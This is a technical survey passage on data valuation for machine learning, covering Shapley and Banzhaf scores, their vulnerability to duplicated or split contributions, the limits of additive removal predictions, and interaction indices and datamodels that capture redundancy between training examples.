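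Leave-one-out resists copying but rewards splitting most of all, because each of k necessary parts gets the full effect of 1. Splitting a necessary contribution into two necessary parts multiplies its total weighted Banzhaf value by 2w, while copying it multiplies the total by 2(1 − w). Only w = 1/2, the ordinary Banzhaf value, rewards neither, because merging two players leaves their combined value unchanged.

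The neutrality doesn't extend to three players, so someone who owned all three documents in the running example would still gain by registering them separately. Rescaling the scores can also remove the neutrality. Voting theorists usually rescale Banzhaf scores to add up to 1, and *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) gives examples in which splitting helps a player, hurts it or makes no difference when such indices set the payoffs.

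Merging can also increase contributors' combined credit. If the suppliers of examples 1 and 2 agree to offer their documents only together, their total Shapley value rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the value assigned to the supplier of example 3 falls. *Collusion properties of values* (1994) studies agreements in which two players remain separate, but one acts for the other or each acts for both. These agreements never change the sum of the two players' Banzhaf values, but they can change the sum of their Shapley values.

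Van den Brink (2012), in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks*, proves that no rule can divide exactly the total effect among the players, leave them nothing to gain by colluding, and give null players 0. A market that has a fixed budget and pays nothing for useless data therefore needs some other way to deal with false names.

### Scoring clusters of similar examples

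Burnat and Davidson propose deciding what counts as one contribution before computing any scores. Their method groups submitted examples into clusters, using evidence such as matching hashes, similar embeddings or records of a common source. It replaces each cluster with a standard representative, so that extra copies can't add influence in training. It then computes a semivalue with the clusters as players and divides each cluster's score among the accounts that contributed to it.

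In the running example, documents 1 and 2 form one cluster and document 3 forms another. Both clusters are necessary, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Dividing the first cluster's value equally between its two documents gives shares of (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), which no semivalue could produce when applied to the three documents separately.

Burnat and Davidson tested the method with a logistic regression on synthetic data held by eight providers, with 60 examples each. The table shows a dishonest provider's total payment as a multiple of what it would have received if honest, averaged over 50 runs.

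| Manipulation | Shapley | Banzhaf, not rescaled | Clusters, by similarity | Clusters, true owners known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicating examples across false accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Splitting data among three accounts without copying | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Clustering by similarity removed the gain from copying but had no effect on the gain from splitting a dataset across accounts, because the parts may not resemble one another. Detecting a split requires evidence about who controls the accounts.

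The results also depend on how similar two examples must be to count as the same. With a looser threshold, the clusters mixed data from unrelated providers and the gain from splitting rose to 1.84, worse than with no clustering. A threshold that works for one kind of data may not work for another. For CIFAR-10 photographs, thresholds of 0.90 and above removed the gain from near-duplicates, while for news articles the threshold had to be 0.90 or lower.

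Even if the clusters are perfect, each cluster's score must still be divided within it. Suppose two providers hold the same document, one with two accounts and the other with one. Dividing the score equally among accounts gives the first provider 2/3. Burnat and Davidson prefer to divide it according to the number of distinct examples each account owns, but this requires a fixed rule for who owns a document that several accounts submitted.

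### Adding up the members' scores

To save computation, a data market may treat each provider's whole dataset as one player. In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee and colleagues show that a provider can then often gain by dividing its data among subsidiaries, which they call a shell company attack. They prove that the provider gains on average when all the data come from the same distribution and each addition of data helps less than the one before, with the decreases getting smaller.

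Their remedy is a fifth axiom, *faithfulness*, which requires that a group's score not depend on how the other providers' data are grouped. The only rule that satisfies both this axiom and versions of the four Shapley axioms for groups gives each group the sum of its members' individual Shapley values. Dividing a fixed set of examples among more companies can't change that sum.

Lee and colleagues tried both approaches on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, after fine-tuning it on four brands' logos, with 30 images per brand. When they divided Google's and Sprite's images into groups of 20 and 10, the usual group scores of those brands rose. Google and Sprite then each got more credit than Vodafone for images generated by requesting a Vodafone logo. The shares stayed stable under the faithful rule.

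The faithful rule doesn't prevent copying, because each copy is a new member with its own score. The provider who submits two or three copies of a shared document still gets 2/3 or 3/4. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates first. They describe protecting against both kinds of manipulation for general outcome functions as an open problem. Burnat and Davidson propose forming clusters first, then adding up the Shapley values of the clusters each provider owns.

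The faithful rule also ignores what a supplier's examples achieve together. In the running example, a supplier who owned both copies would get 1/3 under this rule, but 1/2 if counted as one player. A supplier who owned examples 1 and 3, which produce the behavior by themselves, would get 5/6 instead of 1.

### Putting originals first

*Rethinking Data Value* develops Asymmetric Data Shapley, which drops the symmetry between originals and copies by placing them in ordered groups. Each group's total credit is the value it adds to the groups before it, so copies that come after the originals and improve nothing get 0.

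With ordinary Shapley values, someone who copied an entire dataset would get credit for half of the total effect, by symmetry. *Rethinking Data Value* reports that in 100 simulated markets, adding one set of exact copies halved the original data's credit, and adding a second set reduced it to a third. Under the ordered rule, the original data kept all its credit.

The ordered rule can also favor derived data. When the simulated providers generated new examples of an underrepresented class, the model improved. The Shapley value credited most of the improvement to the original data and almost none to the new examples, while the ordered rule credited all of it to the new examples.

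Order also matters when a model trains in stages. Suppose a dataset improves a model by 5 in the first stage, and an identical dataset adds 1 in the second because the model has already learned most of that content. Scored in training order, the datasets get 5 and 1. If the second dataset would also have added 5 to the untrained model, each dataset has a Shapley value of 3.

The drawback is that the scores depend on the whole order, and knowing who copied whom determines only part of it. With examples 1 and 3 ahead of the copy, example 2, the scores were (1/2, 0, 1/2). If example 3 instead entered production at the same time as the copy, the groups would be {1} and {2, 3}, and the scores would be (0, 0, 1). Example 1, the original, would then get no credit because it has no effect until example 3 arrives.

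*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets a market specify only the known ordering relations. If the only requirement is that example 1 precedes example 2, three orders remain and the scores are (1/3, 0, 2/3). The method can also make some contributors more likely to come later, for instance because their data are less trustworthy. In *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026) penalize orders that violate a stated priority instead of forbidding them. They found that different settings gave substantively different valuations of the same data.

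### Which copy is the original

Swapping examples 1 and 2 in the running example leaves every value of v unchanged. The values of v therefore give no basis for crediting one example more than the other, however a rule weights the subsets. Evidence of which came first must come from other sources, such as timestamps, processing logs or license records.

Burnat and Davidson point out that two identical submissions look the same whether one person controls both accounts or two people collected the data independently. A rule can still resist copying by giving both accounts one payment to share equally, but it can't distinguish between two people receiving one share each and one person receiving both.

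Relying on outside records also gives people a reason to falsify them. If someone copies example 1 and backdates the copy, example 2, the ordered rule with example 3 in the first group gives the copier 1/2 and the true author nothing. Under the ordinary Shapley value, each would receive 1/6.

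## What individual scores can say about removing several examples

Someone who wants to get rid of a behavior, or who has to delete everything a supplier provided, needs to know the effect of removing several examples together. With one score per example, the obvious estimate is the sum of the removed examples' scores, called an additive prediction.

Individual scores can mispredict the effect of removing examples even when there are only two. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are 1/2 for each member of a pair, whether the two are redundant or jointly necessary. Both rules therefore predict a loss of 1/2 from removing one, when the true loss is 0 if the pair is redundant and 1 if it is jointly necessary. Leave-one-out is right about single removals, but it predicts that removing both causes a loss of 0 for the redundant pair and 2 for the jointly necessary pair, when the true loss is 1 in each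 case.

The running example has the same problem:

| Examples removed | True loss | Leave-one-out sum | Shapley sum | Banzhaf sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

No set of scores can be right about every removal, because examples 1 and 2 would each need a score of 0, but their scores would also need to add up to 1. The scores (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) keep the error to at most 1/3 for every removal, and no scores have a smaller maximum error.

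### Different outcome functions with the same scores

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, without assumptions about v, neither a sum nor any other calculation from Shapley values alone can reliably identify which of two subsets, S₁ or S₂, gives the better outcome. The paper evaluates any procedure, including a random one, by adding two success rates: the lowest chance of a right answer among outcome functions for which S₁ does at least as well as S₂, and the lowest chance among those for which S₂ does better. Tossing a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and no procedure based only on Shapley values can exceed 1.

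The reason is that many outcome functions share the same scores. Even if v(empty) is 0, an outcome function for 20 examples consists of more than a million numbers, but there are only 20 scores. The proof changes v without changing any Shapley value by adding a bonus to every subset that contains exactly one member of some group T of two or more examples. In any order of arrival, the first member of T gains the bonus and the second loses it. Each member is as likely to come first as second, so the gains and losses cancel out in the average. If T is chosen so that only one of S₁ and S₂ receives the bonus, a large enough bonus (or penalty) reverses their ranking.

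The redundant pair and the necessary pair differ by exactly this kind of bonus. Their outcomes are the same when both examples are present or both are absent, and differ by 1 when only one is present.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three clients who supply training data for a model. The test set comes in equal parts from three sources, A, B and C. In the first case, each client has data from a different source. In the second, clients 1 and 2 each have data from both A and B, and client 3 has data from C.

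| Clients included | Accuracy, first case | Accuracy, second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone, or 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every client's Shapley and Banzhaf values are 1/3 in both cases, so you can't tell from either value that clients 1 and 2 duplicate each other in the second case. Removing client 1 reduces accuracy by 1/3 in the first case and has no effect in the second.

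The theorem requires the two subsets to be different, and neither can be empty or the full training set. It also requires at least three examples, because with only two, the difference between their Shapley values is exactly v({1}) − v({2}). The proof also allows v to be as large as necessary. If v has to stay between 0 and 1, some scores determine v completely. An example can have a Shapley value of 1, for instance, only if adding it always raises the outcome from 0 to 1. "No better than guessing" therefore describes the worst case over all possible outcome functions. The example of the three clients shows that scores can also be ambiguous when v is an ordinary accuracy.

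Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to other semivalues, including the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out. Their claim is slightly too strong for leave-one-out, since leave-one-out scores do show which of two single deletions would do more harm.

### When the ranking is enough

Choosing the best k examples is easier than predicting losses, because it requires only the order of the scores. Wang and colleagues identify two situations in which choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values gives the best subset.

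In the first case, k examples are clean and the rest have faults such as wrong labels. If replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers the outcome, whatever else is in the training set, then the k examples with the highest Shapley values form a best subset of size k. The difference between a clean example's Shapley value and a bad one's is a weighted sum of the effects of such replacements, so the clean example scores at least as high. Replacing the bad examples in any other subset of size k with clean ones, one at a time, never lowers the outcome, so the clean subset is at least as good. The guarantee covers only subsets of size k, so it doesn't help someone who has room for only half of the clean examples.

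The second situation covers every size. It requires an outcome function of the form

v(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ), summed over the members of S

where f is an increasing function, though it may have flat stretches. Wang and colleagues call this a *monotonically transformed modular function*. Each example has a fixed weight, and all the interactions come from f. One case is whether a kernel classifier, which takes a weighted vote of its training examples, labels a given test point correctly. The vote is a sum, and f turns it into 0 or 1.

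The running example also has this form. Examples 1 and 2 have a weight of 1 each, example 3 has a weight of 2, and the behavior appears when the total is at least 3. Shapley values therefore correctly select example 3 and one of the copies as the best pair, although they mispredict the losses. The redundant and necessary pairs also have this form, with weights of 1 and cutoffs of 1 and 2 respectively. Both pairs have the same scores and weights, so the difference in the effect of a deletion comes only from f, which can't be determined from the scores.

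Accuracy on a whole test set is an average of many such functions with different weights, so it doesn't necessarily have the same form. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* therefore computes scores for each test point separately and combines them nonlinearly.

Wang and colleagues tested Shapley selection for logistic regressions on several datasets. With clean data, the selected subsets were about as good as average random subsets and much worse than the best of 50,000 random ones. When many labels were wrong, the selected subsets came close to the best random ones or beat them.

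Wang and colleagues also tried to predict when selection would work. They made 200 versions of each dataset, with between none and half of the labels flipped, and fitted a transformed sum to the 40,000 training results already collected to estimate the Shapley values. The better the fit, the closer the selected subset generally came to the best one they had found. When the fit was poor, the quality of the selection varied widely, as expected if this form is sufficient but not necessary for good selection. They are less confident that the fit can be used to compare datasets from different domains.

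### The best additive prediction

If someone has to use an additive prediction, the best scores depend on how much data they will remove. Suppose each example stays in the training set independently with probability a. The prediction is

b + Σ θᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is 1 if example i stays and 0 if it goes. The aim is to choose b and the coefficients θᵢ to make the average squared error as small as possible. Since the variables zᵢ are independent, linear regression gives each coefficient separately:

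θᵢ = Cov(v, zᵢ) / Var(zᵢ)

The variance of zᵢ is a(1 − a). The covariance is a(1 − a) times the difference between the average outcome with example i and the average outcome without it. That difference is the expected marginal contribution of i when each other example is present with probability a, so

θᵢ = gᵢ(a)

The best coefficient is therefore the height of the marginal-contribution curve at *a*. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) proves a more general version, in which each example can have its own probability of staying.

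The Banzhaf value, gᵢ(1/2), is thus the best score for predicting what happens when someone removes a random half of the data. Leave-one-out is the limit of gᵢ(a) as a approaches 1, where removals are tiny. The Shapley value is the average of the best coefficients over all values of a, so it is a compromise between removal sizes. In the running example, no single value of a makes the Shapley values (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) the best coefficients.

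At a = 1/2, the best additive prediction for the running example is

−1/4 + z₁/4 + z₂/4 + 3z₃/4

The prediction is exactly right for the full set. It gives 3/4 for {1, 3} and {2, 3}, where the outcome is 1, and 1/2 for {3}, where the outcome is 0. The average squared error over all eight subsets is 1/16. Since the variance of v is 15/64, the prediction explains 11/15 of the variance, or about 73 percent.

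The share that an additive prediction can explain also depends on a. It is 2(1 − a)/(2 − a) for two redundant examples and 2a/(1 + a) for two necessary ones.

| Probability that each example stays | Redundant pair | Necessary pair | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 18% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 67% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 95% | 92% |

When 90 percent of the data stays, a necessary pair usually fails because one of its members is gone, and individual scores can represent that. A redundant pair fails only if both members are gone, which individual scores represent badly. The running example has a high share at 0.9, 92 percent, because most failures come from losing example 3. That high share doesn't make the scores reliable for predicting what happens when both copies are deleted.

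These figures also assume that the constant b is free to vary. Subtracting scores from the known outcome of the full set fixes b, which can give worse predictions. The value of b doesn't affect how subsets are ranked, so it doesn't matter for measures such as the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between additive predictions and retraining results.

The Shapley value is the best additive prediction in a different sense, which Faigle and Grabisch (2016), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, trace to work by Charnes and colleagues in 1988. Set v(empty) to 0 and require the scores to add up to v(N). Among all such scores, the Shapley values minimize

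Σ w(|S|) [v(S) − Σ xᵢ]²

The outer sum runs over all subsets S except the empty and full ones, and the inner sum runs over the members of S. Each subset of size s has weight (s − 1)! (n − s − 1)! / (n − 2)!. The total weight of all subsets of size s is proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), so very small and very large subsets matter most. With 100 examples, the subsets of size 99 have about 25 times the total weight of those of size 50, although there are far more subsets of size 50.

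### What an additive prediction misses

A datamodel is a statistical model that predicts the outcome of training from the list of examples included, and it is fitted to retraining results. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Datamodels* with a linear version. They trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and, for each test image, fitted a prediction that adds up a coefficient for each training example included. These coefficients are close to Banzhaf values, apart from estimation error and the effect of a penalty that shrinks them and sets small ones to zero. The predictions correlated at more than 0.99 with the average results of training on new subsets.

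Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, investigate why something as complicated as training a neural network should be so nearly additive. They begin by rescaling each inclusion variable to have mean 0 and variance 1:

uᵢ = (zᵢ − a) / √(a(1 − a))

Any outcome function v can be written as a sum of products of these variables, with one coefficient for each set of examples. The products for different sets are uncorrelated, so the variance of v is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. The best additive prediction keeps only the constant and the terms for single examples, so the variance it misses is the sum of the squared coefficients for sets of two or more.

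For the running example at a = 1/2, this gives

v = ⅛(3 + u₁ + u₂ + 3u₃ − u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃ − u₁u₂u₃)

The single terms contribute (1 + 1 + 9)/64 = 11/64 to the variance. The three pairs contribute 3/64 and the triple 1/64, which together are the missing 4/15 of the total variance.

The same coefficients correct the prediction for removing a group. Deleting both copies from a random half of the data lowers the outcome by 3/8 on average. Each copy has a Banzhaf value of 1/4 and is present half the time, so the two scores together account for 1/4. The remaining 1/8 comes from the term u₁u₂.

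Saunshi and colleagues estimate the missing part without fitting a datamodel. They draw a random subset, then make a second one by keeping each example's status with probability ρ and otherwise drawing it afresh. The average product of the two outcomes is

h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

where Bₖ is the sum of the squared coefficients for sets of size k. If similar subsets give similar outcomes, not much of the total can belong to large sets, whose contributions fade fastest as ρ falls. Measuring h at a few values of ρ gives estimates of B₀ and B₁, and h(1) gives the total, so subtraction leaves the missing part. The number of models this requires depends on the desired precision but not on the number of training examples.

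Saunshi and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 test examples. The outcome was the *margin*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the correct label's probability to that of the most likely wrong label. For almost half of the examples, the missing share was below 0.1. The fit was best where the models were confidently right or confidently wrong. However, they divide by the average squared outcome rather than its variance, so the missing share can be small when the average outcome is far from zero, even if the scores don't predict how the outcome changes. This may account for some of the good fit on confident predictions. In the running example, the missing share is 1/6 by their measure and 4/15 when dividing by the variance.

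They also describe a case in which adding up scores fails badly. Suppose a model classifies a test image correctly if its training set includes at least 11 of 21 related images, and each related image is included with probability 0.9. A single related image changes the result only if exactly ten of the other 20 are present, which has a probability of about 0.000006. Summing the expected effects of deleting 11 related images predicts that the probability of a correct classification will fall by about 0.00006. It actually falls by almost 1, because the remaining ten are never enough.

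Choosing a different outcome to predict can prevent this. If the probability of the correct label rises along a smooth S-shaped (logistic) curve with the number of related images, its log-odds are an exact sum over the images, so additive predictions of them are perfect. Ilyas and colleagues fitted their datamodels to the margin, which is similar to the log-odds, and Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the good fit. In the transformed sums above, taking log-odds undoes f. No transformation can undo a sharp cutoff, because all totals on the same side of it give the same outcome.

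Linear datamodels do less well on some newer tasks. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on different selections of facts about sport and music. On new selections, a linear datamodel explained 58 percent of the variance, while a datamodel that allowed for interactions explained 67 percent.

### Two pairs of substitutes

Heidari and colleagues also describe a function that defeats scores more thoroughly than the running example does. Suppose an answer requires two facts, and the training set has two copies of each. Examples 1 and 2 state the first fact, and examples 3 and 4 state the second:

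v = (z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂)(z₃ + z₄ − z₃z₄)

All four examples play the same role, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4, and any two have a summed score of 1/2. Yet removing examples 1 and 2 destroys the behavior, while removing examples 1 and 3 changes nothing. The Banzhaf values are all 3/8 and the leave-one-out effects are all 0, so their sums don't distinguish the two removals either.

When each example is kept with probability 1/2, the best additive prediction explains 4/7 of the variance. Its coefficients are equal, so it depends only on how many examples are left and explains none of the variance among subsets of the same size.

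Ranking fails too. All four examples have the same score, so the ranking can't determine which two to choose, and a random choice gives a working pair two times out of three. This function is not a transformed sum. If it were, {1, 3} and {2, 4} would each need a larger total weight than either {1, 2} or {3, 4}. That is impossible because {1, 3} and {2, 4} together contain each example once, as do {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so their combined weights are equal.

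Heidari and colleagues built a task of chained additions with a similar structure. In one version, each chain required two relations, and three interchangeable groups of data taught each relation. If the outcome on one chain is idealized as 0 or 1, the best additive prediction at a = 1/2 would leave 60 percent of the variance unexplained. When the outcome was the log-probability of the correct answer, a linear datamodel left 69 percent unexplained after 512 training runs and 67 percent after 1,024, so more runs barely helped. A datamodel that allowed for interactions left only 7 percent unexplained, so most of the variation was not noise.

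Combining several rules would not help with the two pairs. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (2026) shows that even all the semivalues together reveal only the total of each example's marginal contributions over the subsets of each size. Suppose the copies were instead 1 and 3, and 2 and 4. Those totals, and therefore every example's semivalues, would be the same. But removing examples 1 and 2 would then leave the behavior intact, while removing 1 and 3 would destroy it.

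## Measuring redundancy and complementarity directly

Individual scores can't distinguish the two pairs of substitutes, because averaging each example's marginal contributions hides which other examples were present. The second difference, v(S, i, j) − v(S, i) − v(S, j) + v(S), keeps that information for a pair. It is negative when i and j are redundant and positive when they are complementary. Averaging it over subsets gives a score for the pair, just as averaging marginal contributions gives a score for one example.

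### Scores for pairs

Let gᵢⱼ(t) be the expected second difference of examples i and j when every other example is present with probability t. The polynomial form of v gives

gᵢⱼ(t) = Σ c(A) t^(|A| − 2), over all sets A that contain both i and j

The *Banzhaf interaction index* is gᵢⱼ(1/2), which counts every subset of the other examples equally. The *Shapley interaction index* is the area under the curve from 0 to 1, which gives every subset size the same total weight. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) compares these and other indices as ways to explain how a model's inputs, such as the words in a sentence, interact. The formulas are the same for training examples.

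With only two examples, the only subset to consider is the empty set. The second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if either example suffices, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 if both are necessary. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are 1/2 for each example in both cases, so the sign of the second difference distinguishes the two cases while the individual scores do not.

The sign of the index also distinguishes redundancy from complementarity in larger groups, although the index can become small. If ten copies are each sufficient for the behavior, the Banzhaf interaction index for any two of them is −1/256 and the Shapley interaction index is −1/9. If ten examples are all necessary, the indices for any two are +1/256 and +1/9.

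In the case of two pairs of substitutes, every example had the same individual score, but the Banzhaf interaction index is −3/4 for two copies of the same fact and +1/4 for sources of different facts. These values show that removing both copies of one fact would do more damage than removing one copy of each.

### What the indices preserve

The Shapley interaction index leaves the individual Shapley values unchanged. Those values already add up to the total effect, so adding the pair scores usually makes the sum differ from it. Two other indices also change the individual scores, so that the individual and pair scores together add up to the total effect, a property called efficiency.

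*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) gives each example only its effect by itself, v({i}) − v(empty). To score a pair, it puts all the examples in a random order, takes the second difference at the set of examples that come before both members, and averages over orders. This score equals the average of gᵢⱼ with weight 2(1 − t), so small subsets count most. Under the index's extra axiom, if an outcome requires all the members of some set, no smaller group should get credit for it, except groups of the largest size that the index scores.

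Tsai and colleagues propose Faith-Shap, an index that chooses scores for examples and pairs so that their sum over a subset S is as close as possible to v(S), with no error on the empty and full sets. It weights the squared errors so that the Shapley value is the best additive prediction. The resulting pair score is the average height of gᵢⱼ with weight 6t(1 − t), so medium-sized subsets count most.

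The table gives all four indices for the running example.

| Index | Examples 1, 2, 3 | Pair {1, 2} | Pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3} | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | −1/2 | 1/2 each | 3/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4, 1/4, 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/2 each | 7/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0, 0, 0 | −1/3 | 2/3 each | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | −1/2 | 1/2 each | 1 |

Every index identifies examples 1 and 2 as redundant and the other pairs as complementary. Faith-Shap is the most useful of the four for prediction. Its scores predict 5/6 for {1, 3}, where the outcome is 1, and 1/6 for {3}, where the outcome is 0. The error is 1/6 on every subset except the empty and full sets. Adding up the ordinary Shapley values instead gives 2/3 for {3}.

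The indices can disagree about the sign when a pair is complementary in some subsets and redundant in others. Tsai and colleagues describe eleven people working on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the result, but each pair subtracts 0.1 through poor cooperation. The second difference for two people is 1.9 with nobody else present, −1.1 with one other person, and −0.1 in larger groups. The Shapley-Taylor index for each pair is +0.1, the Shapley interaction index is 0, Faith-Shap gives −0.09, and the Banzhaf interaction index is −0.11. The values differ because the indices put different weights on the one case in which the two people strongly help each other, when nobody else is present.

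The sign can also change during training. Heidari and colleagues trained models on arithmetic expressions with two to five operators. They randomly split the data for each number of operators in half, trained on all 256 combinations of the eight parts, and calculated interaction indices every two epochs. For five-operator problems, the two halves of the five-operator data were complementary around when models learned to solve these problems, but redundant by the end of training, with a Banzhaf interaction index of about −0.20. A likely reason is that one half was too little data to succeed early on but nearly enough later.

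### Second-order influence

Calculating these indices exactly requires training on many subsets. Influence functions extended beyond the first derivative can estimate some interactions from a single trained model. The ordinary influence function assumes that the parameters change in proportion to the change in training weights, and that the outcome changes in proportion to the change in parameters. Researchers have tried to improve on each assumption.

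Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, work on the movement of the parameters. Let p be the fraction of the training set in the group G, and let H_G be the average Hessian of its members' losses. Their first-order estimate of the shift from removing G is

d = H⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓᵢ / (n(1 − p)), summed over the members of G

The factor 1 − p allows for the extra weight that each remaining example has once the group is gone. For the model that learns the mean of n numbers, this change alone makes the estimate exact. The next order adds a correction:

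shift ≈ d + [p/(1 − p)] (H⁻¹ H_G d − d)

The correction depends on whether the group supplied more or less than its share of the resistance to movement in the direction d. A group of copies typically supplies more, so removing them all makes the parameters move further than d suggests. The formula ignores the third derivatives of the loss.

For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the second-order estimates correlated better with the results of retraining, especially for large groups. When Basu and colleagues removed more than 36 percent of the images at random, the correlation almost always improved by more than 40 percent. When all the removed images came from one class, the correlation improved by at least 15 percent even for small groups. For a neural network with two hidden layers, however, both kinds of estimate were far too small and did not correlate significantly with the results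 of retraining.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* keeps the linear estimate of how the parameters move and improves the estimate of how the outcome responds. Its outcome f is a loss, so lower values are better. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, so that removing example i shifts the parameters by about uᵢ/n, and let H_f be the Hessian of f. The estimated change in f from removing a group is

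(1/n) Σ ∇fᵀuᵢ + (1/(2n²)) Σ Σ κ(i, j), where κ(i, j) = uᵢᵀ H_f uⱼ

The single sum is the ordinary influence estimate. The double sum runs over all ordered pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. Each pair of different examples appears twice, so removing both raises f by κ(i, j)/n² more than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. This excess is the second difference of f when all the other examples are present. Because f is a loss, a positive κ means the examples are redundant.

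κ describes only the neighborhood of the full training set, whereas the interaction indices average over many subsets. In the running example, the second difference of examples 1 and 3 is 0 when example 2 is present, so even a perfect estimate of this kind would miss that they are complementary. The correction is also 0 if f is linear in the parameters. For instance, if f is the mean in the one-parameter model, H_f is 0, even though the effects of removing several numbers aren't additive.

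For logistic regression with two classes, κ has a form that is easy to interpret. Let xᵢ be the input features of example i, yᵢ its label (0 or 1) and σᵢ the model's predicted probability that the label is 1. Then

κ(i, j) = (σᵢ − yᵢ)(σⱼ − yⱼ) xᵢᵀ M xⱼ, with M = H⁻¹ H_f H⁻¹

The factor xᵢᵀ M xⱼ measures how similar the inputs are in the directions that matter for f. Suppose it is positive and the model predicts 0.7 for one example and 0.6 for the other. If both labels are 1, the first two factors multiply to (−0.3)(−0.4) = 0.12, so the examples are redundant. If the second label is 0, the product is (−0.3)(0.6) = −0.18, so they are complementary. Similar examples repeat the same evidence when their labels match, but together they help the model locate the boundary between the classes when their labels differ.

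The formula also implies that examples the model already fits well hardly interact. If the model predicts 0.99 for two copies labeled 1, the product of their errors is only 0.0001. The method could therefore understate redundancy among copies of an example the model has learned thoroughly. Ordinary influence functions also have trouble in this case.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* compares the estimates with retraining for six combinations of dataset and model, ranging from logistic regression on digits to a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The removed groups consisted of similar examples, chosen to make the test hard for additive methods. The new estimate had the highest rank correlation with the true changes in all six cases, up to 0.67 higher than that of the first-order estimate. Basu and colleagues' correction gave unstable results. Using both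 corrections together made little difference in some cases and made the results substantially worse in others, perhaps because a neural network's parameters don't necessarily change smoothly as the training weights change.

The pair terms can also help choose data. Adding examples instead of removing them reverses the sign of the first-order sum but not of the pair terms. A selection procedure can then repeatedly add the example that gives the lowest estimated loss. A candidate that resembles examples already chosen has a positive κ with them, which raises its estimated loss.

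In the test on Llama-3.1-8B, this procedure made a separate selection for each of seven tasks, each time choosing 13,534 examples, or 5 percent, from a pool of about 270,000 instructions and answers. The average score after fine-tuning was 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for the examples with the highest first-order influence. The two influence methods differed only in the interaction term. Adding it had the largest effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the score rose from 19.4 to 52.7. Random selection scored 46.8 on those problems, and choosing examples whose internal representations resembled the target problems scored 58.4. The new method scored highest of the six methods on five of the seven tasks.

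### Datamodels with interactions

Another approach is to train on a sample of subsets and fit a datamodel that includes interactions. The simplest is a quadratic datamodel, which is a linear datamodel with an added coefficient for every pair of examples. If each example is present with probability 1/2, the best quadratic prediction explains 93 percent (14/15) of the variance in the running example, compared with 73 percent for the best additive prediction. For the two pairs of substitutes, the quadratic prediction explains 92 percent and the additive one 57 percent.

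But the number of coefficients grows quickly. With 24 training units, a quadratic datamodel has 301 coefficients and a cubic one, which also includes triples, has 2,325. With 1,000 units, there are about half a million pairs and 166 million triples.

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, avoid separate coefficients for interactions by predicting from similar subsets. Their units are mostly whole training tasks. If S₁, …, Sₘ are the subsets with measured outcomes, the prediction for a new subset S is

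Σ θₖ exp(−γ D(S, Sₖ))

where D is the number of units that belong to one subset but not the other. The fitted weights θₖ determine how much each measured subset contributes, and γ sets how quickly its contribution fades with distance. This *kernel datamodel* has one weight per measured subset, however many units might interact.

Zhang and colleagues also connect linear datamodels with influence functions. The two give nearly the same scores if units don't interact. When units do interact and each is present with probability p, a unit's linear coefficient differs from its influence score by roughly (1 − p) times the sum of its interactions with the other units. This is roughly how much the unit's marginal-contribution curve changes between t = p and t = 1.

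The kernel datamodel predicted actual results better than a linear datamodel on every task that Zhang and colleagues tested, but the size of the gain varied. For a small transformer learning modular addition, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.30 with the kernel datamodel and 0.18 with the linear one. When the units were examples in a prompt about coin flips, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.43. For a reinforcement learning benchmark of ten robot tasks, they were 0.80 and 0.76.

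### Many interactions, few numbers

A behavior that needs several facts, each with several interchangeable sources, is especially awkward for quadratic and cubic datamodels. If G₁, …, Gₖ are the groups of sources for the k facts, then

v = [1 − Π(1 − zⱼ)] × … × [1 − Π(1 − zⱼ)]

with one bracket for each fact and each product running over that fact's sources. Multiplying out the brackets produces a term that contains every source of every fact. With ten facts and three sources each, the polynomial has terms involving up to 30 examples and about 282 million terms in all.

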